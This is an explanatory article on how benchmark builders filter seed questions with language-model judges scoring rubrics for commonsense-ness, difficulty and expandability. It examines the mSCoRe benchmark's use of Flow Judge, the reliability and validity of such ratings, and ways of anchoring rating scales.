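# Filtering benchmark questions with language-model ratings of commonsense-ness, difficulty and expandability

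## What does it mean to filter benchmark questions with a scored rubric?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method of scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question has an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Many builders choose questions from an existing pool, such as an older benchmark or the messages people have typed to a chatbot, instead of writing every question themselves. A seed question is a question from such a pool, which a builder may pick and perhaps later rewrite into harder variants.

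Filtering with a scored rubric is one way to choose questions. The builder writes a rubric, which names a property the questions should have and describes what earns each score, or level, on a scale that starts at 1. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then gives every seed question a level. A model in this role is called an LLM judge, whether it is a general model working from a prompt or one trained specially for scoring. The builder keeps only the questions that score well.

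*mSCoRe* (Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen, 2025), a multilingual benchmark of commonsense reasoning, used three such rubrics together. Commonsense-ness is the extent to which people can answer a question from knowledge that the general population shares. Rated difficulty is the judge's estimate of how hard the question is, from reading it. Expandability is the extent to which someone could elaborate the question into a harder but still valid one.

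### Why builders select

The most obvious reason is cost. Each question adds computing costs every time someone runs the benchmark, and there is an upfront cost if people or models have to check and rewrite it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to choose a number of test items that balances statistical power against budget. Ngo and colleagues also cite cost as a reason for using only a small subset of their questions.

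Another reason to filter is quality, since old pools contain bad questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a human inspection of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, found about 30 of them invalid. Roughly one of the 30 was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. The other 28 or so were invalid because of faults in the automatic grading, which careful reading of the questions would not have caught, so the finding supports filtering less strongly than the total suggests.

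Saturation is probably the most important reason now. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest yet seen. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

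The count of 29 depends on how the standard error is calculated. The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes a benchmark more likely to be judged saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band of the index. Benchmark builders can still use the order to see which question pools are most saturated, and the obvious response is to look for harder questions. But the same analysis found less saturation in larger test sets, so a builder who discards nine in ten seed questions may end up with a harder test that has too few questions to separate two good models.

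### Rating a question and grading an answer

Research on LLM judges mostly concerns grading what a model wrote, rather than rating benchmark questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines LLM judges that way in its glossary, and defines a rubric as a set of levels with criteria that "a response must meet". In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, each a comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

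Rating seed questions belongs to a smaller branch of research on LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists three functions of these judges, which are evaluating performance, improving models, and constructing data. Filtering is part of constructing data. Papers differ on what to call a model that does this. A checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reserves "LLM-as-evaluator" for judging model output and uses "LLM-as-annotator" for labelling text that no model wrote, so a model that rates human-written questions would count as an annotator. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) uses "annotator" for qualitative coding and "judge" for a model that rates things on quality criteria.

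A grader evaluates an attempted answer, often against an answer key. A judge rating a seed question may also see the key, but there is no attempt to evaluate yet, so it has to predict. A commonsense-ness score is a guess about what most people know, a difficulty score is a guess about how well people or models will do, and an expandability score is a guess about what a later rewriter will be able to do with the question.

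Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, used language models both to rate questions and to grade answers. To build a hard benchmark from a large collection of messages that real users had sent to chatbots, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to score each message from 1 to 10 for its potential to test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They ended with 200 messages to which GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-4 had all given at least 9. They then put these messages to a range of models and had GPT-4 grade the replies. GPT-4 did both tasks, but doing one reliably would not have shown that it could do the other reliably.

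*DKL* (2026), a more recent paper on teaching new knowledge to language models, separates filtering questions from grading answers more clearly. One Llama model rated question–answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers dropped every pair that scored below 10. This reduced one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, but this figure doesn't show how many sound pairs it also removed. A different Llama model then marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers checked those marks separately against human labels.

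Some LLM judges assess a question using models' responses to it as well as its text. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* tested such a judge as part of its GSM8K inspection, and 98% of the questions the judge flagged as invalid were invalid. The judge saw each question with its answer key and several models' responses, which gave it evidence of how the question worked in use. A judge rating a new seed question doesn't have that evidence.

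### From a criterion to a shortlist

The procedure starts with the criterion, usually written as a question, such as "Does answering this need only everyday knowledge?" Each score level then needs an anchor, which is a description or worked example that defines the level. Just an instruction to rate from 1 to 5 would leave the meaning of each score up to the judge.

The builder then puts the rubric and one seed question into a prompt. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* includes a simple prompt of this type, from a study by Lubos and colleagues in which a model assessed written software requirements. The prompt named a quality, defined it, supplied the requirement, and required a yes or no with an explanation. Rubrics for filtering more often call for a number, which a short program must extract from the reply. Some replies contain no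 score, or a 3.5 on a scale of whole numbers, so the builder needs a rule for handling them, such as asking again, that does not favour one kind of question.

If there are several criteria or judges, their scores have to be combined. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes how two judges, GPT-6.1-Sol and Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 3,200 machine-generated test items from 1 to 5 on four rubrics. For each batch of 200 items, the researchers took each judge's mean score and averaged the two. This works for judging a whole batch, but a filter needs a score for each question. Averaging also lets a high score from one judge offset a low score from another. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by requiring a 9 from all three models.

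The last step is to choose which questions to keep. The builder can set a threshold and keep every question that scores at or above it, without fixing the number in advance. Alternatively, the builder can rank the questions and keep the best 200, or as many as the budget allows, without fixing a minimum score. Ranking works poorly on short scales because many questions tie. For example, two rubrics with three levels and one with five give only nine possible totals, so among 5,000 seed questions hundreds will share the same total, and the cutoff after the 200th will very likely fall inside a tie.

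### An invented example

Suppose someone building a commonsense benchmark has two seed questions. The first is "Where would you put a wet umbrella when you come indoors?", with the options umbrella stand (the correct answer), bathtub, wardrobe and bookshelf. The second is "Which of these antibiotics most raises the risk of bleeding in a patient who takes warfarin?", with four drug names as options. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the question needs a pharmacist's knowledge. The questions and all the scores are made up, but the scales come from Ngo and colleagues, with three levels for commonsense-ness, five for difficulty and three for expandability.

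The umbrella question gets a 3 for commonsense-ness, the level for answers that most people would find apparent from everyday experience. It gets a 1 for difficulty because answering it takes one obvious step. It gets a 3 for expandability because a rewriter could add a carpeted hall, a host who is fussy about the floor, or a toddler who pulls things over. The warfarin question gets a 1 for commonsense-ness and, say, a 4 for difficulty. It also gets a 3 for expandability, since kidney disease or a second medicine would complicate it.

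| | Scale | Umbrella | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense-ness | 1–3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rated difficulty | 1–5 | 1 | 4 |
| Expandability | 1–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 3–11 | 7 | 8 |
| Average after rescaling each score to 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

If the builder adds up the raw scores, the warfarin question scores higher than the umbrella question. The difficulty scale has twice the range of each of the other two, so it gets twice the weight in the sum, although nobody chose that weighting. Rescaling each score (subtract 1, then divide by the number of levels minus 1) puts the umbrella question narrowly ahead. The two would have tied if the judge had given the warfarin question a 5 for difficulty.

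A floor is safer here. If the builder accepts nothing below 3 on commonsense-ness, they reject the warfarin question regardless of its other scores and keep the umbrella question. A second floor of 2 on difficulty would remove the umbrella question too. That question is currently too easy to separate good models, so it is worth keeping only if someone plans to rewrite it. The expandability score is meant to identify questions suitable for such rewriting.

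Scores are reliable to the extent that they stay the same when the same judge repeats the rating or another judge does it. If ten runs with one judge all give the umbrella question a 1 for difficulty, the rating is reliable in the first sense. The warfarin question's difficulty rating might be less reliable across judges. Another judge could defend a 2 because a pharmacist recalls the answer in a single step, and the disagreement would be about whether difficulty should be rated for a pharmacist or for someone else.

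Validity is how far the scores track the property they are meant to measure. Suppose the builder tries the umbrella question on 100 people and 30 get it wrong by choosing the bathtub, a sensible place for a wet umbrella. The judge rated the question "very easy" all ten times, so repeating the rating would not have exposed the problem. Norman and colleagues call test–retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself, necessary but insufficient. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Among the judges they studied that compare answers, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.95 for self-agreement while clearly favouring answers because of their position.

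Zheng and colleagues checked on a small scale whether their question ratings were valid. They took 50 messages that scored above 8 and 50 that scored below 2, and looked at how users had voted between replies from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4, the stronger model, won 52% of the time on the high-scoring messages and 22% on the low-scoring ones. With 50 messages in each group, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the check covers only one pair of models, and it tests whether the messages separate strong models from weak ones, which is related to difficulty but not the same.

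The main alternative to predicting difficulty with a rubric is outcome-based screening, in which the builder runs models on the seed questions and selects questions based on which ones the models get wrong. This gives measured difficulty, the share of a stated group of people or models that answers a question wrongly. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, though to breed better models rather than to build a benchmark. They use a task's pass rate across their current models to decide whether its next variant should be harder, easier or merely different, and they discard tasks that no model solves.

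Screening of this kind takes more work as the pool grows. Running eight models on 5,000 questions means producing and grading 40,000 answers, while one judge with three rubrics produces 15,000 short ratings. The results also depend on which models are tested, and a question that all of them fail may be very hard or may have a wrong answer key. A pass rate also doesn't measure commonsense-ness. A model can miss the warfarin question because it lacks pharmacology knowledge and the umbrella question because two of the options are reasonable, but the results show both only as wrong answers.

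## How did the mSCoRe benchmark choose its questions?

Ngo and colleagues had a judge rate seed questions from two pools, one of which had already gone through a form of outcome-based screening. The general part of the benchmark tests everyday knowledge in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and draws its seeds from an existing dataset, mCSQA. The social part tests knowledge of how people behave in different cultures, and draws its seeds from CultureBank, a collection of customs that people had described on TikTok and Reddit.

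Filtering was the first of four steps. In the other three, a language model turned each remaining seed question into harder variants with written-out reasoning. Ngo and colleagues kept 200 seeds for each language and 200 each from TikTok and Reddit, or 1,400 in total. Each seed appears at four levels of complexity, starting with an unexpanded version, so the benchmark has 5,600 questions and a flaw in one seed can affect four of them.

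Two hundred seeds equal 1.3% to 2.0% of mCSQA's questions in each of these languages, or 13% to 20% of its test questions, and just under 2% of CultureBank's entries from each source. These shares don't show how strict the filter was, because many more seeds may have passed than Ngo and colleagues had the budget to use.

### The general seeds: mCSQA

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) created the commonsense questions in *mCSQA* separately in each language, because translation can destroy the distinction a question depends on. One of their Japanese questions asks which of five words goes with an elderly person, and all five translate into English as "me". To save money, they had GPT-3.5 write the questions for about $0.002 each, compared with their figure of $0.33 for CommonsenseQA, the hand-written English dataset they modelled theirs on.

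Sakai and colleagues started with ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts. They picked sets of three concepts with the same link to a fourth, such as monkey, lemur and jellyfish, which ConceptNet lists as things found in a cartoon. For each of the three, GPT-3.5 wrote a question that only that concept was supposed to answer. The model then added two more wrong options without being shown the question. One resulting question is which animal is known for playful behaviour and agile movements. The options are orangutan, jellyfish, lemur, gorilla and monkey, and a reader could reasonably argue for at least two of them.

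GPT-3.5 then tried to answer the questions. If it picked the keyed answer, the question went into the dataset as "Easy" without a human check. If it got the question wrong, two crowd workers reviewed the question, the options and the key. The question went in as "Hard" only if both agreed that the answer followed. Sakai and colleagues report that the workers rejected about a quarter of the English and Japanese questions they saw.

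So nobody checked most of the pool. Easy questions make up 64% (Chinese) to 82% (German) of the test set in the five languages that mSCoRe uses. GPT-3.5's agreement with a key it wrote itself is weak evidence that the key is right, since the same false belief could produce both. Sakai and colleagues had five new crowd workers per language answer random samples of 100 questions, and took the majority answer. In these languages, the majority agreed with the key 87% to 96% of the time. The majority chose a different answer on about 8 questions in 100, although Sakai and colleagues treat these figures only as a rough reference.

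People did worse on the Hard questions than on the Easy ones, and Sakai and colleagues accept that some of the Hard questions may still be flawed. For example, when asked which types of aquatic animals are common in the open sea, GPT-3.5 chose "marine life", which counts as wrong because the key is the narrower "oceanic fish". This could make the question difficult or just badly written. None of the rubrics in the mSCoRe filter covers whether the key is right or whether a second option is defensible.

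### The social seeds: CultureBank

To build *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) started with 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts tagged as being about culture shock or cultural differences. A small classifier picked out the relevant comments, and Llama-2-70B extracted details such as the cultural group, the setting, who was acting and what they did. They then clustered similar descriptions, dropped clusters with fewer than five, and had another model summarise each remaining cluster. An entry might record that people in Japan don't tip. Each entry also has an agreement level, which is the share of descriptions in the cluster that support the claim. The process produced 11,754 entries from TikTok and, when repeated on Reddit, another 11,236.

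Four annotators checked a random sample of 200 entries. They judged about 85% to be meaningful rather than generic, and could trace 93% to 94% to information online. Shi and colleagues chose traceability, a lower standard than truth, because personal accounts of a culture are difficult to fact-check.

Ngo and colleagues describe CultureBank as containing real-world social questions, but its core entries are summaries of behaviour. Shi and colleagues also had a model write a question for each entry, and annotators found that 86% of these questions were grounded in the entry. For mSCoRe, however, a model wrote a new question and answer for each seed in the second step, after the filtering, so the judge rated each situation before its benchmark question was written.

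This matters most for difficulty. From the entry about tipping in Japan, a model could write a question about whether to leave money on a restaurant table in Tokyo, or one about a Japanese visitor whose American host has just left a 20% tip and looks annoyed at being asked why. The entry's difficulty rating would be the same for both questions.

### The rubrics

The general part uses three rubrics, each with a short paragraph describing every level. The social part uses rubrics with the same three names but different wording, and adds a fourth for what Ngo and colleagues call "multiculture-ness". The table paraphrases every level. "Rated difficulty" refers to the criterion they call complexity.

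| Criterion and level | Question from mCSQA | Situation from CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense-ness 1 | Needs formal reasoning and specialist expertise; an average person would struggle without study | Needs expertise, such as detailed cultural protocol or insider knowledge |
| Commonsense-ness 2 | Needs some specific knowledge or deduction; an average person might succeed with thought, or be misled | Common sense helps with part of it, but some elements need cultural knowledge |
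| Commonsense-ness 3 | Basic shared knowledge is enough; most people should find the answer apparent | General social norms are enough to respond suitably |
| Rated difficulty 1 | Very easy to understand; one obvious step | One cultural aspect; little or no special knowledge |
| Rated difficulty 2 | A couple of straightforward steps | A couple of cultural elements, with nuances that are easy to grasp |
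| Rated difficulty 3 | Several steps and multiple elements; many people need to pause | Several elements and perspectives; some cultural knowledge needed |
| Rated difficulty 4 | Hard to understand; may involve abstract ideas or misleading information | Many elements and intricate social dynamics; considerable cultural competence needed |
| Rated difficulty 5 | A long chain of reasoning, possibly with specialist knowledge | Deeply intertwined elements and ambiguous cues; expert knowledge needed |
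| Expandability 1 | No real room to add anything without changing what the question is | Tied to one cultural framework; hard to move to another setting |
| Expandability 2 | Room for a few extra conditions or perspectives | Can take some new cultural elements or participants, with adjustments |
| Expandability 3 | Ample room for new variables that would demand advanced reasoning | Takes new elements and participants easily; works in many settings |
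| Multicultural-ness 1 | Not used | Mainly one culture |
| Multicultural-ness 2 | Not used | Two cultures, though one may dominate |
| Multicultural-ness 3 | Not used | A balanced blend of more than two cultures |

The new wording changes what some of the scales measure. Difficulty mostly measures how many reasoning steps someone needs to answer an mCSQA question, but for CultureBank situations it measures how many cultural elements are involved and how much someone has to know about them. A difficulty rating of 4 therefore means something different for a social seed than for a general seed, and a social seed with that rating may be hard only for people outside the culture.

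The commonsense-ness rating changes less, but it no longer refers to a correct answer. Instead, the judge decides whether ordinary social sense would let someone respond suitably. The tipping entry would probably get a 2, because a visitor's general idea of good manners might well suggest leaving some money. Many of the customs worth collecting are like this, so commonsense-ness conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the social part.

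A general seed scores well on expandability if someone could add complications to it. A social seed must also be adaptable to other settings, so a custom specific to one ceremony could score badly even if a writer could add many complications within that ceremony.

Ngo and colleagues added the multicultural-ness scale to select the situations with the most culturally distinctive elements, but its levels measure how much a situation mixes cultures. A wedding custom found in a single region gets a 1, even though it is about as distinctive as a custom can be. The tipping entry also gets a 1, or perhaps a 2 if the judge counts the foreign visitor. A 3 requires at least three cultures in one situation, and few summaries of online comments about culture shock seem likely to qualify.

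### The judge

Ngo and colleagues used Flow Judge, a language model trained for scoring. It has 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Flow AI built it on Phi-3.5-mini, a general model from Microsoft. Flow Judge writes a short justification and then a score, using the user's rubric.

Speed is an obvious reason to choose a judge like this. In Flow AI's technical report on the model, *Flow Judge*, a single GPU took about 22 minutes to process 10,000 test items. At that speed, rating all 13,636 English questions in mCSQA on three rubrics would take roughly an hour and a half. Ngo and colleagues also describe the judge as comparable in accuracy to much larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

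That comparison needs care because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied Flow Judge's training scores. Flow AI started with 31 criteria, written or reviewed by people, for judging qualities of AI output such as relevance and tone. Each had a rubric in three formats: pass/fail, three levels and five levels. Language models adapted these to 14 fields, such as law and healthcare, and made them more complex and varied. Claude then invented example tasks and responses, aiming for a particular score each time. GPT-4o and Claude scored each example independently, and Flow AI combined their scores into one label. The company then trained Flow Judge on about 3,600 labelled examples.

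Flow AI tested the judge on criteria that it had not seen in training. Its scores had a linear correlation with the labels of 0.89 on three-level rubrics and 0.92 on five-level rubrics. mSCoRe uses both scale lengths. But the test labels also came from GPT-4o and Claude, so the figures show how well a small model had learned to imitate two larger ones, not how well any of the three agrees with people.

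The way Flow AI built the test set probably raised the correlations, too. It discarded examples on which GPT-4o and Claude gave completely opposing scores, which removed some of the hardest cases. It also had Claude write examples for every level and then thinned out the most common scores. Correlations tend to be higher when items are spread across the whole scale. Most items in a pool of short commonsense questions may belong on one or two levels, which would make them harder to separate.

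Feedback Bench, a separate collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on five-level rubrics, may be a better guide. Flow Judge's correlation with those scores was 0.79. Human labels provide some evidence too, but for a different task, spotting claims in a response that the source material doesn't support. Flow Judge was right 81% of the time on one such test, the question-answering part of the RAGTruth dataset.

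All of these tests involved grading responses. The standard prompt, reproduced in Flow AI's model card *Flow-Judge-v0.1*, describes the judge's job as evaluating a task carried out by an AI system. Even the version without an input has a slot for that system's output. If Ngo and colleagues used the standard prompt, they would have had to put their seeds in that slot, and the prompt would have presented them to the judge as an AI system's attempt at a task.

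It's hard to say how much this matters. A judge that follows written levels carefully should be able to apply them to a question. The difficulty scale is the main concern. Flow AI's model card describes the three- and five-level scales as running from negative to positive, so the judge has learned from examples in which a high score means good quality. On the difficulty scale, a 5 just means "very hard". The judge might therefore give a clear, well-made question a higher difficulty score, even though clarity usually makes a question easier.

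Language is a more definite problem. Flow AI fine-tuned the judge only on English and did not systematically test it in other languages, but 800 of the 1,000 general seeds in mSCoRe are in German, French, Japanese or Chinese. Phi-3.5-mini supports all four, so Flow Judge could probably read the questions, but rating them is harder. Giving the Japanese question about the elderly person a 3 for commonsense-ness requires knowing that Japanese speakers associate different words for "me" with different kinds of people, and that nearly all of them know this. The social seeds from TikTok largely avoid the language problem because Shi and colleagues collected English comments.

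Flow Judge may have another weakness in rating the social seeds. Flow AI left structured data, such as records with named fields, out of the training examples. On the part of RAGTruth where a model turns such records into text, Flow Judge's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.34, compared with 0.89 on the question-answering part. CultureBank entries are also records with named fields. If Flow Judge received them in that form, it was rating a kind of input that Flow AI had already found it handled poorly.

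Flow AI also warns that the judge may struggle with evaluations that take several steps of reasoning. The upper levels of the difficulty rubric seem to require such reasoning, since the judge has to work out how long a solution is before it can tell a 3 from a 5. For specialised or highly complex uses, Flow AI strongly recommends first testing the judge itself (a meta-evaluation), for example by comparing its scores with people's on a sample. Scoring cultural situations, or questions in four languages that the fine-tuning didn't cover, seems to be such a use.

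### Missing details

Ngo and colleagues published mSCoRe at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. Their August 2025 preprint includes the full rubrics, but they did not explain how they used the scores to choose a shortlist. They may have required a minimum on every scale, added the scores up, or done something else. A specialist item like the invented warfarin question can be selected if the scores are added up but rejected if every scale has a minimum, so nobody can reconstruct the selection from the rubrics alone.

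Ties make this worse. If the seeds were ranked by total score, choosing exactly 200 would very likely have required a tiebreak, which could have been anything from a random draw to file order.

The preprint also doesn't report score distributions, so it isn't clear which rubrics most affected the selection. If, for example, Flow Judge gave 95% of the mCSQA questions a 3 for commonsense-ness, which would be unsurprising for a dataset built from everyday concepts, the selection would have depended almost entirely on difficulty and expandability. If it gave almost every question a 2 for difficulty, that rubric would have had little effect.

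Publishing the scores would also have let readers easily check the difficulty ratings. mCSQA already labels its test questions Easy or Hard, based on whether GPT-3.5 could answer them. If the ratings measure difficulty reasonably well, the Hard questions should score higher on average. If they didn't, that would be a reason to distrust the ratings, though not a conclusive one, since some Hard questions are probably just faulty.

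Ngo and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's scores and human ratings, in English or any other language. This is the most serious omission, given what Flow AI recommends and how much this task differs from those Flow AI tested. Human ratings of even a small sample in each language could have shown whether the judge distinguished the levels.

Ngo and colleagues also don't compare the selected seeds with unfiltered ones, so the closest available comparison is between two separate sets of results. GPT-4o averaged 79% on mSCoRe's unexpanded general questions across the five languages. In tests by Sakai and colleagues, the older GPT-4 averaged 76% on the full mCSQA test sets in the same languages, without worked examples in the prompt. These scores don't suggest that the filter picked harder questions. But GPT-4o is a different model, and Ngo and colleagues prompted it to reason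 step by step using a list of named skills, so either difference could hide a real increase in difficulty. Running the same models with the same prompt on 200 randomly chosen mCSQA questions per language would have been a much better test.

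## How should the levels of a rating scale be written?

Good anchors ensure that two judges who give a question a 4 mean the same thing. The mSCoRe rubrics anchor every level with a short paragraph but contain no worked examples, and some paragraphs describe several properties at once.

The idea of anchoring a scale comes from psychology. In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall wanted head nurses in different hospitals to rate nurses by a common standard. They collected examples of good and bad behaviour for each quality, such as conscientiousness. A second group then saw the examples without their labels and matched each one to a quality. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that this group often matched to a different quality. From the rest, they chose as anchors the ones that raters placed at similar points on the scale. Psychologists call the result a behaviourally anchored rating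 scale. Benchmark builders can easily run a similar check by removing the scores from a rubric's worked examples and seeing whether other raters give them the same scores.

Rubrics for LLM judges often have a simpler format. *Prometheus* (Kim et al., 2023) trained a judge on rubrics that state a criterion and then describe each score from 1 to 5. The mSCoRe rubrics have much the same format.

### Four kinds of scale

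The simplest scale is a range of numbers whose meaning is left to the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried one as a baseline in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026). They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

A second kind of scale has anchors at only some points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CS-54K*, built a set of about 54,000 questions and answers from AI research papers, and estimated difficulty with a prompt from Data-Juicer, a software library for preparing data. With this prompt, a judge gives five ratings from 1 to 5, for language, conceptual depth, prior knowledge, number of steps and ambiguity. All five have the same anchors: 1 is novice-friendly, 3 is intermediate and 5 is expert-level. Leaving 2 and 4 without anchors does little harm, because a judge can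 use them for cases in between. Sharing the anchors is a bigger problem, because "expert-level" has a clear meaning for prior knowledge but not for ambiguity.

The third kind describes every level, in anything from a line to a paragraph. In *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one line for each of five labels, from "very easy" to "very hard". They were choosing training problems, not benchmark questions, and used the ratings to remove some of the easy and medium ones. Their descriptions give a judge a rough idea of each level but leave the boundaries unclear. "Very easy" means minimal reasoning, and "medium" includes anything with multi-step processing, so a problem with two trivial steps fits both.

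Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) wrote fuller descriptions in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*. They generated multiple-choice questions from formal definitions of concepts in fields such as materials science, and had GPT-5.4 rate the quality of each question on three five-level scales. One scale measures how faithfully the correct option reproduces the formal definition. A 5 means every constraint is intact, a 3 means one is weakened or slightly misleading, and a 2 means a key constraint is missing or wrong. Anyone who can read the definition can check the score. The relevance scale is less precise. A 3 on that scale covers questions that are "too easy, too obscure, or contrived", so a builder who sees a 3 doesn't know which fault to fix.

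Describing every level didn't bring the judge into close agreement with a person. On 20 questions, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 4.0 and a domain expert's averaged 3.33, and the two scores differed by an average of 1.33 points per question. Vaidya and colleagues take this as support for the judge, because both averages are above the middle of the scale. But they kept questions with a mean score of at least 3, and a difference that large could easily change whether a question passes. The sample is too small to show whether the scale, the judge or the expert caused the disagreement.

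### Descriptions with worked examples

The fourth kind adds examples to the descriptions. Zhou and colleagues did this in DeLeAn ("demand-level annotation"), a set of 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand a question makes. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much time it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and each level usually has a description and three examples. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess, based on the number of options. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and called the result ADeLe.

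Zhou and colleagues also wanted a 3 on one scale to be comparable with a 3 on another, so they tied the levels to the proportion of people who could succeed. They thought of the knowledge scales as running roughly from elementary school to graduate study. They estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, and used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

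In the more formal version, a question's level is the highest l for which at least 95% of samples of 10^l people contain someone who answers correctly. "Highest" must be a slip for "lowest", since larger samples are always more likely to contain a correct answer. With that correction, the rule implies the shares below, provided nothing else about the question stops people from answering. The examples come from the scale for abstraction and learning.

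| Level | Share of people who should succeed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 95% | Naming Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | 26% to 95% | Continuing the sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 | 3% to 26% | Working out what a "brolly" is when Alice opens one in the rain |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% | Working out from several passages that "zork" probably means squirrel, and how the word behaves |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% | Learning Go after chess and discovering how groups of stones serve several purposes at once |
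| 5+ | Below 0.03% | Designing a new electronic instrument from blueprints of synthesizers, amplifiers and effect pedals |

The population shares don't fit the examples. Far more than a quarter of people could surely guess what a brolly is, and far more than 3% could work out that a zork is some kind of animal. The abstraction rubric also doesn't state the population rule, so GPT-4o had to rely on the descriptions and examples. It's safer to treat the levels as a sensible order than as estimates of how many people would succeed. The levels still seem usable, since GPT-4o's ratings were close to a consensus of human raters.

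The Lincoln example is at level 0 because it requires recall rather than abstraction, even though many people couldn't answer it. A separate scale covers the knowledge it requires. Other DeLeAn examples also show what a scale should ignore. A Mathematical Olympiad problem gets only a 2 for how unusual it is, because problems like it are fairly common. Showing what to ignore may be the best reason to include examples, since a very hard question with a low score shows more clearly than a description that the judge should ignore general difficulty.

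### Do written levels improve the ratings?

Zhou and colleagues tested this, and the results are mixed. They had GPT-4o rate the questions twice, once with their bare 1-to-5 prompt and once with a single five-level scale for overall difficulty that gave a description and three examples for each level. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a predictor to estimate from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

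| Ratings used by the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One bare difficulty rating, 1 to 5 | 0.729 |
| One difficulty rating with described levels and examples | 0.704 |
| Six yes/no ratings of the type of task | 0.659 |
| All the DeLeAn ratings | 0.838 |

The bare prompt beat the described scale for all 15 models, possibly because the described levels combine attention, comprehension, reasoning and expertise, so a judge has to decide how to weigh them. Some of the scale's examples, such as tracking orange spheres on a screen or monitoring four video feeds from an airport, are also unlike any text question. The bare prompt may also have done better because it asked what GPT-4o itself found difficult, and the predictors had to anticipate language models' mistakes. That would help less if a benchmark builder wanted to know what people find difficult.

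The separate DeLeAn scales did much better than either single rating. Having more ratings doesn't fully explain this, because the six yes/no ratings did worst of all. The choice of scale also seems to have mattered more than the choice of judge, since the AUROC was still 0.803 when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B applied the DeLeAn rubrics in place of GPT-4o.

But the predictors were trained on thousands of graded answers to combine the ratings, and someone filtering new seed questions doesn't have those answers. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed formula instead, the best version scored 0.757 and still needed an estimate of each model's abilities. The advantage over the bare prompt also shrank on unfamiliar material. In the hardest test, the DeLeAn ratings scored 0.747 and the bare prompt 0.699.

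### One property per scale

These results favour separate scales for separate properties, although Zhou and colleagues didn't isolate that choice from the others. A simpler argument for separate scales is that a question can move up a level on a mixed scale for a reason the builder would dislike.

One of the five ratings in CS-54K's difficulty prompt is for ambiguity, defined as having multiple valid interpretations. Suppose the ratings count equally and a clear question gets 3, 4, 4, 4 and, for ambiguity, 1, an average of 3.2. If someone rewrites it so badly that its ambiguity rating rises to 5, the average rises to 4.0, and the question is rated as more difficult only because it is badly worded.

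This probably did little damage in CS-54K. Wang and colleagues used the difficulty scores to give their training and test sets a similar mix of questions, not to choose the hardest ones. They had also run a filter to remove ambiguous questions before scoring difficulty, although the scoring then counted ambiguity as difficulty. A benchmark builder who reused the prompt to pick hard questions could end up with many flawed ones.

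Zhou and colleagues handled ambiguity better. They had GPT-4o rate it on a separate scale from 1 to 5, so it didn't count in a question's favour, and removed the questions with the worst score. A human reviewer checked 50 of those worst ratings, agreed with 70%, disagreed with 22% and was unsure about the rest, so the filter did throw out some good questions.

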